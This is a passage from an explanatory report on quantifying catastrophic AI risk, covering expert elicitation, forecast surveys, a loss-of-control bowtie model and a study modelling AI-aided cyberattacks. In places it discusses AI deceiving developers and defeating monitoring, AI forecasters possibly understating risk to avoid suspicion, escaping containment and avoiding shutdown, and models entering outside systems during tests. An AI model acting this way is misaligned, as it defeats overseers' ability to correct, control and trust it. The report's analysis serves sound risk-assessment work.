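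An invented example shows how much can depend on the experts. Suppose records suggest that 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and tests suggest that an AI model gives each group a 3 percent chance of completing the technical work. Nobody has data on how likely a completed attack is to kill a million people, and experts' answers range from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The frequency of catastrophe is then somewhere between

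20 × 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.0006 per year

and

20 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.06 per year

The hundredfold range comes entirely from disagreement among the experts. Better records and tests could shift the range but could not narrow it.

### How to ask experts for a number

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. The organisers first define the event precisely enough that somebody could later tell whether it had happened, and give all the experts the same evidence. Each expert then privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and says how likely the true value is to lie between the lowest and highest. Organisers often ask for the lowest and highest values first, because experts who start with the best estimate tend to add too narrow a margin around it.

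Next, a facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts discuss their reasons. They then revise their estimates in private, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. Finally, the organisers combine the revised estimates. The Delphi method, a well-known version of this procedure, repeats the questions over several rounds. MIT Sloan describes its purpose as clarifying where experts agree and disagree.

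Suppose four experts give best estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10 percent for the probability of an attack that kills a million people. During discussion, they discover that the fourth expert had included attacks that cause only financial damage. That expert lowers the estimate to 1 percent, which reduces the average from 3.15 to 0.9 percent. The other three still disagree by a factor of 20, and a good facilitator would not press them to compromise.

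The form of the question can affect the answer more than the discussion does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Experts may be less swayed by how a question is asked, but few of them have much practice with probabilities below 1 percent either.

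### Current estimates

The institute also regularly surveys experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 people that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (now more than 800 million people) within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

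The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. The median probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 1 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5 percent if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces its Automated AI Risk Outlook, which used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at launch. The models estimated the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population and has AI as its proximate cause. On 10 September, the median forecast was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median was 6 percent, the other two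 forecasts must both have been at least 4.5 percent, so three of the models roughly agreed and Opus 5's forecast was much lower.

A study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland produced much higher figures for a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for the years 2025 to 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If companies and governments carry on as they are, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, the experts' figures are:

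- 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities
- 21 percent for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm
- 18 percent for concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits
- 16.6 percent for competition between developers
- 12.8 percent for false or misleading information

The experts also considered a future in which organisations take cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. They still put the probability of five risks above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

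These categories can overlap, so they are not a scenario set. An AI-designed weapon could count under both of the first two headings, so adding the percentages would not give the total risk. A financial loss of $100 billion would also qualify even if nobody died, which explains part of the gap between 21.5 percent here and the expert panel's 0.3 percent.

This does not explain the whole difference, because the panel also gave a lower figure on a more comparable question. Its median expert gave a 62 percent probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together these imply a probability of about 16 percent by 2031. The MIT experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. They could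 also count intangible harm, which may account for some of the difference, and the rest is disagreement between the two groups.

The best-known disagreement comes from a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median was initially 25 percent among the concerned participants and 0.1 percent among the sceptics, a 250-fold gap. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

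| Source | Who answered, and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | Median expert, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of people die | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, automated outlook | Median of four AI models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe, at least 10% of people die | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 |
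| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned group | Median of 11, May 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 20% by 2100 |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptical group | Median of 11, May 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.12% by 2100 |

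Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their opposing views, so the 250-fold gap does not measure how much experts in general disagree. It does count against Kaplan and Garrick's claim that rational people with the same evidence must reach the same distribution. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well but still hardly changed their estimates. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

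Much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 is a disagreement about timing. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

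### Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each one

Two hypothetical panels show why it matters who holds which view. On one panel, every expert thinks the frequency of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01 per year. On the other, half the experts are sure it is 0.0001 and half are sure it is 0.01. Pooling the answers gives the same frequency distribution for both panels, with an average of about 0.005 per year.

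Everyone on the undecided panel has a reason to want more research, while everyone on the divided panel expects research to prove them right. A government that consulted the divided panel would first have to find out why its members are so sure, which it could not learn from the pooled distribution.

Murphy and colleagues divide the variation in their panel's forecasts into uncertainty within individual experts and differences between them. On questions where experts could give a range, such as how much electricity AI will use, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49 percent of the variation and differences between them for 51 percent. Single probabilities of catastrophe cannot be divided this way, because an expert who answers "2 percent" may be confident in that number or may have chosen it as a compromise between 0.01 and 20 percent.

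Averages can hide disagreement. The MIT study's average of 21.5 percent would result if every expert had given roughly that answer, but also if about four-fifths had said 3 percent and the rest 95 percent. In the second case, the median would be 3 percent and would not reflect the minority's high estimates.

The rule for combining answers can determine the result. Suppose all 11 sceptics had said 0.12 percent and all 11 concerned participants 20 percent. The average is 10 percent, and averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale gives 1.7 percent, though no participant believes either number. The median depends on who is invited. It is 0.12 percent with 12 sceptics and 10 concerned participants, and 20 percent if those numbers are reversed.

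A combined figure can fall outside the range of the experts' estimates. Lohn considers two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15 and 20 percent. If an analyst treats these as independent pieces of evidence and starts from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives 4.2 percent, because two independent judgments that a catastrophe is unlikely are stronger evidence against it than one. If both experts had read the same papers, this method would count the same evidence twice. Logarithmic averaging, which produces a compromise between the two estimates, gives about 17 percent.

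### A model built from published estimates

An assessor can also calculate a new probability from those in the literature. A preprint from June 2026 does this for loss of control by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at a central event. The left side shows six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The right side shows six consequences, from economic breakdown to extinction, with barriers that might limit the harm.

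The deception threat has a probability of 20 percent. Its barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and techniques for keeping its goals in line with people's. They fail with probabilities of 60, 50 and 45 percent, so the chance that deception leads to loss of control is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

The same calculation for all six threats gives a total of 12.4 percent. To allow for uncertainty, the preprint's model uses a lowest, most likely and highest value for each input; for deception these are 15, 20 and 30 percent. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws every input at random from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total is 12.8 percent, and 90 percent of the totals lie between 11.3 and 14.4 percent.

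That interval is narrow for an event that has never happened and might be decades away. It measures only how far the total moves when the inputs vary independently within their ranges. A run may combine a high value for deception with a low one for the failure of an off switch, and the two partly cancel. But if AI turns out to be harder to control than the literature suggests, most of the inputs will be too low at once. The total is 30 percent with every input at the top of its range and 4.3 percent with every input at the bottom.

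The interval also leaves out the possibility that barriers fail together. An AI that could defeat one safeguard might well defeat the next. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as the preprint's central figures allow, the total would be about 38 percent. The preprint acknowledges that it assumes independence and may therefore underestimate joint failures, but it presents the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

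Some of the inputs have little evidence behind them. The 60 percent failure rate for containment draws on a role-playing game in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The 18 percent figure for an AI that seeks power is inferred from a survey in which the median expert gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction. The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as support, but a model that takes inputs from such surveys could be expected to agree with them.

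The preprint's conclusion that mitigation would usually be effective is also doubtful, because it rests on a low severity score that mostly reflects the model's 87 percent chance that people keep control. The score is 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, supposedly for cases in which people have already lost control. But the stated formula multiplies each severity by the probability of losing control, which gives about 1.8 with the central inputs. Without that factor, the result is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the severities of six consequences that can occur together.

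### AI systems as forecasters of AI risk

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models instead and runs every week. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. It can answer hundreds of questions about different dates and levels of harm, which would tire human forecasters.

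AI forecasters have also become accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and too little to distinguish from luck. Alexander concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, including conditional ones about what would happen if some other event occurred.

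One objection to using AI systems to forecast AI catastrophes is that they are estimating their own danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a forecasting model has a harmful aim and would always report a low risk to avoid suspicion. A harmless model reports a low risk 80 percent of the time. A low report then raises the probability that the model has the aim from 10 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 percent. A good record of forecasting elections would not help rule out the aim, because a model with a harmful aim would have no reason to get those forecasts wrong.

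The models' median for 2050 is three times the experts', so the current forecasts do not look like an attempt to play down the danger. But nobody knows the right answer, and even 6 percent could be too low, or too high if the models were trained on a great deal of alarming writing about AI.

A less sinister form of circularity probably matters more at present. The models learned from much of the same literature that the experts read, and they can find the experts' forecasts online, so agreement between the models and the panel is not independent confirmation. All four models also came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and similar training could give them similar blind spots. The panel's 339 members have biases and interests too, and some work for AI companies, but their biases and interests are likely to be more varied than those of four models. Forecasts from other developers' models,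 and from older models less capable of deception, would be a useful comparison.

### From short-term accuracy to rare catastrophes

Forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions is evidence of good habits, such as looking up how often similar things have happened and not overreacting to news. It is much weaker evidence that they can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, for which there are no similar cases to look up and almost no feedback. Even the eventual outcome may do little to show whose estimates were better. The sceptics gave a 99.88 percent probability that AI would cause no existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 80 percent. If no such catastrophe occurs, an observer who started out trusting both groups equally should, by Bayes' theorem, raise their trust in the sceptics only from 50 to 56 percent. The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would provide practically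 no help in choosing between the expert panel's 0.3 percent and the AI models' 0.47 percent.

Researchers could test forecasters on many rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 0.3 percent chance, about three should happen. If ten happen, the forecaster's small probabilities are probably too low. The test could cover dam failures, coups and epidemics, but skill at forecasting these might not carry over to a new technology.

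Short-term questions about AI are closer to the subject, but they may not help decide between the rival views, because people can agree about the next few years and still disagree about the end of the century. Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning the answer to one of the best questions due to be resolved by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. That question was whether evaluators would find abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown in an AI system.

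Superforecasters' record on recent AI progress is also a reason for caution about their forecasts in particular. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The expert panel's own answers show that the speed of progress and the risk of catastrophe are connected, though underestimating progress does not by itself make someone wrong about catastrophe.

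A risk estimate can be out of date as soon as experts give it if they misjudge what AI can already do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that it already had. This made the experts' 1.5 percent estimate more relevant than their 0.3 percent one. They thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent.

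Some of the panel's other forecasts can soon be checked. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Accurate forecasts of this kind would justify more confidence in the experts' figures for the early steps of a cyberattack scenario, such as how often criminals strike and how much they take, but would give much less support to an estimate of how likely one attack is to cause a catastrophe.

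## What did a full attempt on AI-aided cyberattacks produce?

Cyberattacks happen every day and leave records, so quantitative risk assessment is easier to try on them than on pandemics or loss of control. In 2025 the non-profit SaferAI used them for the most complete assessment of an AI risk so far. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. The aim is to turn an AI model's test scores into a claim about harm, for example that a score above some level implies, with 90 percent confidence, expected damage of more than $1 billion a year.

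### Six steps and four factors

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make no real use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as test scores, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
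6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the yearly damage.

For each scenario,

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Multiplying the first three factors gives a frequency, so each scenario still has the frequency and damage that Kaplan and Garrick's definition requires. Counting attackers and attempts separately shows whether AI could let people attack who couldn't before, let existing attackers do more, or both.

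The simulation in step 6 draws a value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the average damage, but it does not simulate good and bad years. The resulting distribution therefore shows how unsure the experts are about the average. It is not a risk curve, so it cannot give the chance that damage in one year will exceed $1 billion. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer such a figure. They also doubt that experts who are asked about averages allow enough for rare, extremely costly attacks.

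### Nine scenarios from 560 combinations

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a route. The attackers come from the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top hacking units of leading states. The targets come from government lists of critical industries, and the routes from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. Murray and colleagues count 560 such combinations.

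To shorten the list, the researchers favoured attacks that had been common and removed unrealistic ones, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list.

| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Small or medium-sized business | Invoice fraud by email |
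| 2 | One to three criminals | Organisation with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| 3 | One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized business | Theft of passwords for resale |
| 4 | Gang of about ten | Bank or internet company | Flooding a service with traffic |
| 5 | Gang of about ten | Small enterprise | Ransomware |
| 6 | Gang of about ten | Large enterprise | Ransomware |
| 7 | Leading state-level institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
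| 8 | Leading state-level institution | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| 9 | Top unit of a leading state | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

The preference for common attacks creates a bias against new ones. Murray and colleagues mention that an AI agent could attack self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven computer worm. That attacker, target and route have little or no history, so the preference would count against the scenario however much damage it could do. The researchers acknowledge this bias but think it may be justified over the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack are likely to be a small share of all attacks.

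Within those 12 months, AI agents broke into organisations without any human attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A few accidents during tests do not show that new kinds of attack cause much of the damage. But every attacker on the list of nine is a person or an organisation, so the list did not cover these cases.

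Multiplying a baseline frequency also doesn't work for new kinds of attack. If nobody has ever tried an attack, its baseline is zero, and ten times zero is still zero. The assessor would have to estimate the number of future attackers directly, which Murray and colleagues regard as a different problem from estimating how much AI adds to an existing kind of attack. They consider their method unsuitable for threats that nobody has thought of. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, calls for regular updates to cover emerging routes of attack, but such updates help only after somebody has noticed the new route.

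### The ransomware calculation

Small-enterprise ransomware is an example of how the researchers arrived at a baseline. In this scenario, a gang with about $1 million in resources breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, locks its files and demands payment.

The researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", groups or individuals who attack with ransomware rented from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people and that 40 percent of those gangs attacked companies of this size. Of the gangs that did, they assumed that 40 percent both copied and locked the data, and that 29 percent of those used the route in the scenario. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

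Three methods gave estimates of how often each gang attacks: 150 times a year based on the hours of work involved, 350 based on records of past victims, and 400 based on how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200, with most weight given to the first method.

Nine stages of the attack can fail. The estimated probability of success at each stage, if the earlier stages succeed, is between 50 and 90 percent. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds.

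The damage estimate assumes that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000.

| Quantity | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

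With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

This corresponds to 128 successful attacks a year.

Multiplying the most likely values does not give the average, because some of the ranges are lopsided. The most likely number of gangs is 10, but the range runs from 1 to 40. A standard formula, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, gives an average of 13.5 gangs. Changing only the number of gangs from 10 to 13.5 raises the total to $138 million, which is one reason to use a simulation instead of a single multiplication.

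Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against outside evidence. If everyone who carries out such attacks earned as much as the members of these gangs, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the check depends on a very rough assumption about incomes and does not test the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage.

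Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes. They altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The test was fairly easy because they had warned the reviewer that some values might be false. Two of the objections were also mild. When they raised one probability from 50 to 85 percent, for instance, the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60.

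At least one assumption in the published baseline is still questionable. The figure of 350 attempts a year comes from records suggesting that each person makes three or four successful attacks a year. The researchers assumed that about one attempt in ten succeeds, which gives about 35 attempts per person and 350 for a gang of ten. But some of those records count victims per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole gang. If the records describe gangs, the figure is 35 attempts, not 350. Using 35 instead of 200 in the formula would reduce the damage from $102 million to $18 million. Readers can find a problem like this only because the researchers published their working, and the researchers say that allowing such scrutiny is one reason to use numbers.

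### Adding AI

The researchers measured AI ability with two sets of hacking tests. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks in each set by difficulty and defined an AI's ability by the hardest task it could reliably solve. They asked experts to estimate each quantity in the ransomware scenario, assuming attackers had unrestricted use of an AI at a given level of ability.

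The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. Because this takes weeks or months, the researchers did it for only one scenario. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, answered in the role of five different security professionals, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

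Some of the model's quantities have little to do with hacking tests. The model links ransom size to Cybench, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, though the researchers suspected that ransom size depends little on either test. The human experts disagreed about whether an AI that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating, and about what keeps new gangs out of the business. Some thought new gangs lacked technical skill, which AI could supply, while others thought the main obstacle was getting established criminals to accept a newcomer.

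A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies, connects the test scores to the four factors and the factors to the damage. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. Such networks often include a "leak" term for ways of succeeding that the model leaves out, much like Kaplan and Garrick's residual category. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity.

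### Human and simulated experts compared

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities of success were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, were up to 70 percent lower than the human ones.

These differences compound because three of the four factors are quantities of this kind. If the simulated experts estimated each of the three 70 percent lower than the human experts did, their total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 times the human total, or about 1/37 of it, even if both groups agreed on the probability of success. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

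Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones are clearly right. A minority of very high estimates pulls the human average above the middle half of the human distribution. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, although they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could. They also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, but this may only be because five roles played by one model are not very different.

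Murray and colleagues recognise that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk. This matters because eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of AI's effect.

### Seven rises and two falls

The researchers compared three levels of AI: the baseline, the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI able to solve every task in both tests. The 2025 models raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in invoice fraud by amateurs, where AI could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The hypothetical AI raised the estimates further.

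The researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so a rise in most of them, as happened in seven of the nine, was likely from the start. We can therefore infer little from the results about how many of the 560 combinations AI makes more dangerous.

In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others it came mainly from AI improving their chances of success or increasing the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that gangs would hold back for fear of the police. The paired scenarios gave no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to switch to larger companies, and the results for electricity companies were mixed.

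In nearly every scenario, the distribution became wider as AI improved. Estimates for the 2025 models could be based on what those models had done, while estimates for the hypothetical AI were forecasts. The tail of very high damage also grew longer in the human experts' distributions, but not consistently in the simulated experts'.

The two falls, in espionage and in ransomware against large enterprises, are probably at least partly an artefact. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools make mistakes and could slow down or mislead already skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

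For example, the estimated number of gangs in the small-enterprise scenario ranges from 1 to 40, with a most likely value of 10 and an average of 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks that AI makes no difference and repeats the most likely value of 10, but gives a range of 8 to 12. The average then falls by 26 percent, to 10, only because the range is narrower. If the averages of all four factors fell by the same percentage, the estimated damage would fall by 70 percent.

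The researchers "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making" and think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Comparisons also need care because of the two falls. A government ranking the scenarios by how much AI increases the risk would put ransomware against large enterprises near the bottom, possibly because of the shape of the ranges.

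The nine totals do not add up to the overall risk from cyberattacks, either, because the researchers had to narrow the scenarios to make them specific enough to estimate. The ransomware model, for example, covers only about ten gangs out of 700 affiliates. The researchers also assumed that defences would not improve in response to AI, and that attackers could get around any safeguards on the models.

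### The attacks of 2026

The study's "current" AI is now more than a year old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Attackers do not need the newest models to benefit. By the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, anyone could by then freely download a model about as good at hacking as the best models of spring 2026, which were newer than those in the study.

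Reported attacks have moved in the direction of the estimates. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September in attacks by people using AI agents. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate more than seven times that spring's. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. In December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, the kind of target in the two sabotage scenarios.

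This supports the models only weakly. Almost anyone who expected AI to help attackers would have predicted a rise, and the study gave no figure for the autumn of 2026. Reports of breaches also don't measure the damage or how much AI contributed to it.

The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. This supports the researchers' decision to concentrate on familiar attacks, at least over a single year. It fits less well with their finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main contributor, though the reports do not distinguish between more attackers and more attempts by each one. The simulated experts may have overestimated how much caution would restrain attackers.

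Murray and colleagues also made a testable prediction. In one of their models, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang carries out so many more ransomware attacks that security companies should notice. Even then, it would be hard to show that AI caused the increase, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

### Harms without a baseline

Murray and colleagues believe the method could also work for biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, though they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A gradual decline in human influence seems to be another harm of this kind.

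None of the nine scenarios is close to a catastrophe. In the larger sabotage scenario, the attackers want to cut power to about a million customers but limit the damage to avoid full-scale retaliation. An assessment of catastrophes would instead have to model attackers who want as much damage as possible, or an AI system whose aims nobody knows. It would also have to model the extreme cases separately, as the researchers recommend, because those cases would account for most of the harm.

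The four factors still make sense for an engineered pandemic: the number of groups, the rate of attempts, the chance of success and the number of deaths. But the baseline frequency is hard to estimate, because the absence of such attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on it but leaves a very wide range below that. Suppose experts agreed that a new AI model would triple the frequency, and that the frequency without AI was between 0.00001 and 0.01 a year. With the model, it would be between 0.00003 and 0.03. A government could use the tripling to compare two safeguards, but could not tell whether the risk was below a limit of 0.001 a year.

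Loss of control has no baseline rate to multiply, since it cannot happen without AI. Assessors would have to estimate every quantity directly, including how often an AI system would try to escape control.

The ransomware model also shows how uncertain a product of several factors can be, even with data from surveys and criminal cases. Its estimate of yearly damage runs from about $29,000, with every baseline quantity at the low end of its range, to about $16 billion, with every quantity at the high end. Those extremes are very unlikely if the errors are independent, and the researchers could at least compare their central figure with the $813 million that victims paid in 2024. Anyone assessing the risk of a pandemic or a loss of control would have no such total for comparison.

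## What if scenarios depend on one another or have no starting event?

The extremes of the ransomware model are very unlikely only if its errors are independent. With AI, there is good reason to expect errors in the same direction, because a system that writes malicious software better than assessors thought will probably also evade detection better than they thought. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that AI capabilities tend to move together in this way, yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

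### Two steps and one unknown

Suppose an attack has two steps, and assessors think the probability of success at each is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal odds. The average for each step is 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that both steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Now suppose both steps depend on the same unknown fact, which is how good the AI is at hacking. Either both probabilities are 0.9 or both are 0.1, so the chance that both steps succeed is

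0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

In general, if two steps have the same uncertain probability p, then

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16. The variance measures how unsure the assessors are, so the error from assuming independence grows with their uncertainty.

The gap also grows with the number of steps. For an attack with nine such steps, the chance of complete success is 0.2 percent if the uncertainties are independent and 19 percent if the steps share one uncertainty. The ransomware model avoided part of this problem by taking all the values in each run from one expert.

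Dependence can also lower the result. If speed helps an AI with one step but makes it easier to catch at the next, one step's chance of success may be 0.9 whenever the other's is 0.1. The chance that both succeed is then only 9 percent.

### The upper end of the risk curve

Suppose a list has ten catastrophic scenarios, and each has a 90 percent probability of a frequency of 0.0001 a year and a 10 percent probability of 0.01 a year. The average total frequency is 0.0109 a year whether or not the scenarios are related, but the distribution around that average depends heavily on whether they are.

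| Uncertainty about the ten frequencies | Median total (per year) | 95th percentile (per year) | Probability that the total exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.2% |
| Shared | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10% |

If the ten scenarios share one uncertainty, their total frequency is probably 0.001, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all ten frequencies are high at once. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would assign that possibility almost no probability.

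The catastrophes themselves can also happen together. Take two scenarios that each occur 0.01 times a year and kill a million people. If they are independent, both will happen in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a fifth of each scenario's occurrences come from a cause that sets off both, both will happen in the same year about once in 500 years. The expected toll is still 20,000 deaths a year, and years with at least one catastrophe become slightly rarer, but years with two million deaths become about twenty times as frequent. The toll could also be higher than two million. For example, a power failure during a pandemic would kill people who might have survived either one alone.

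### One model in many places

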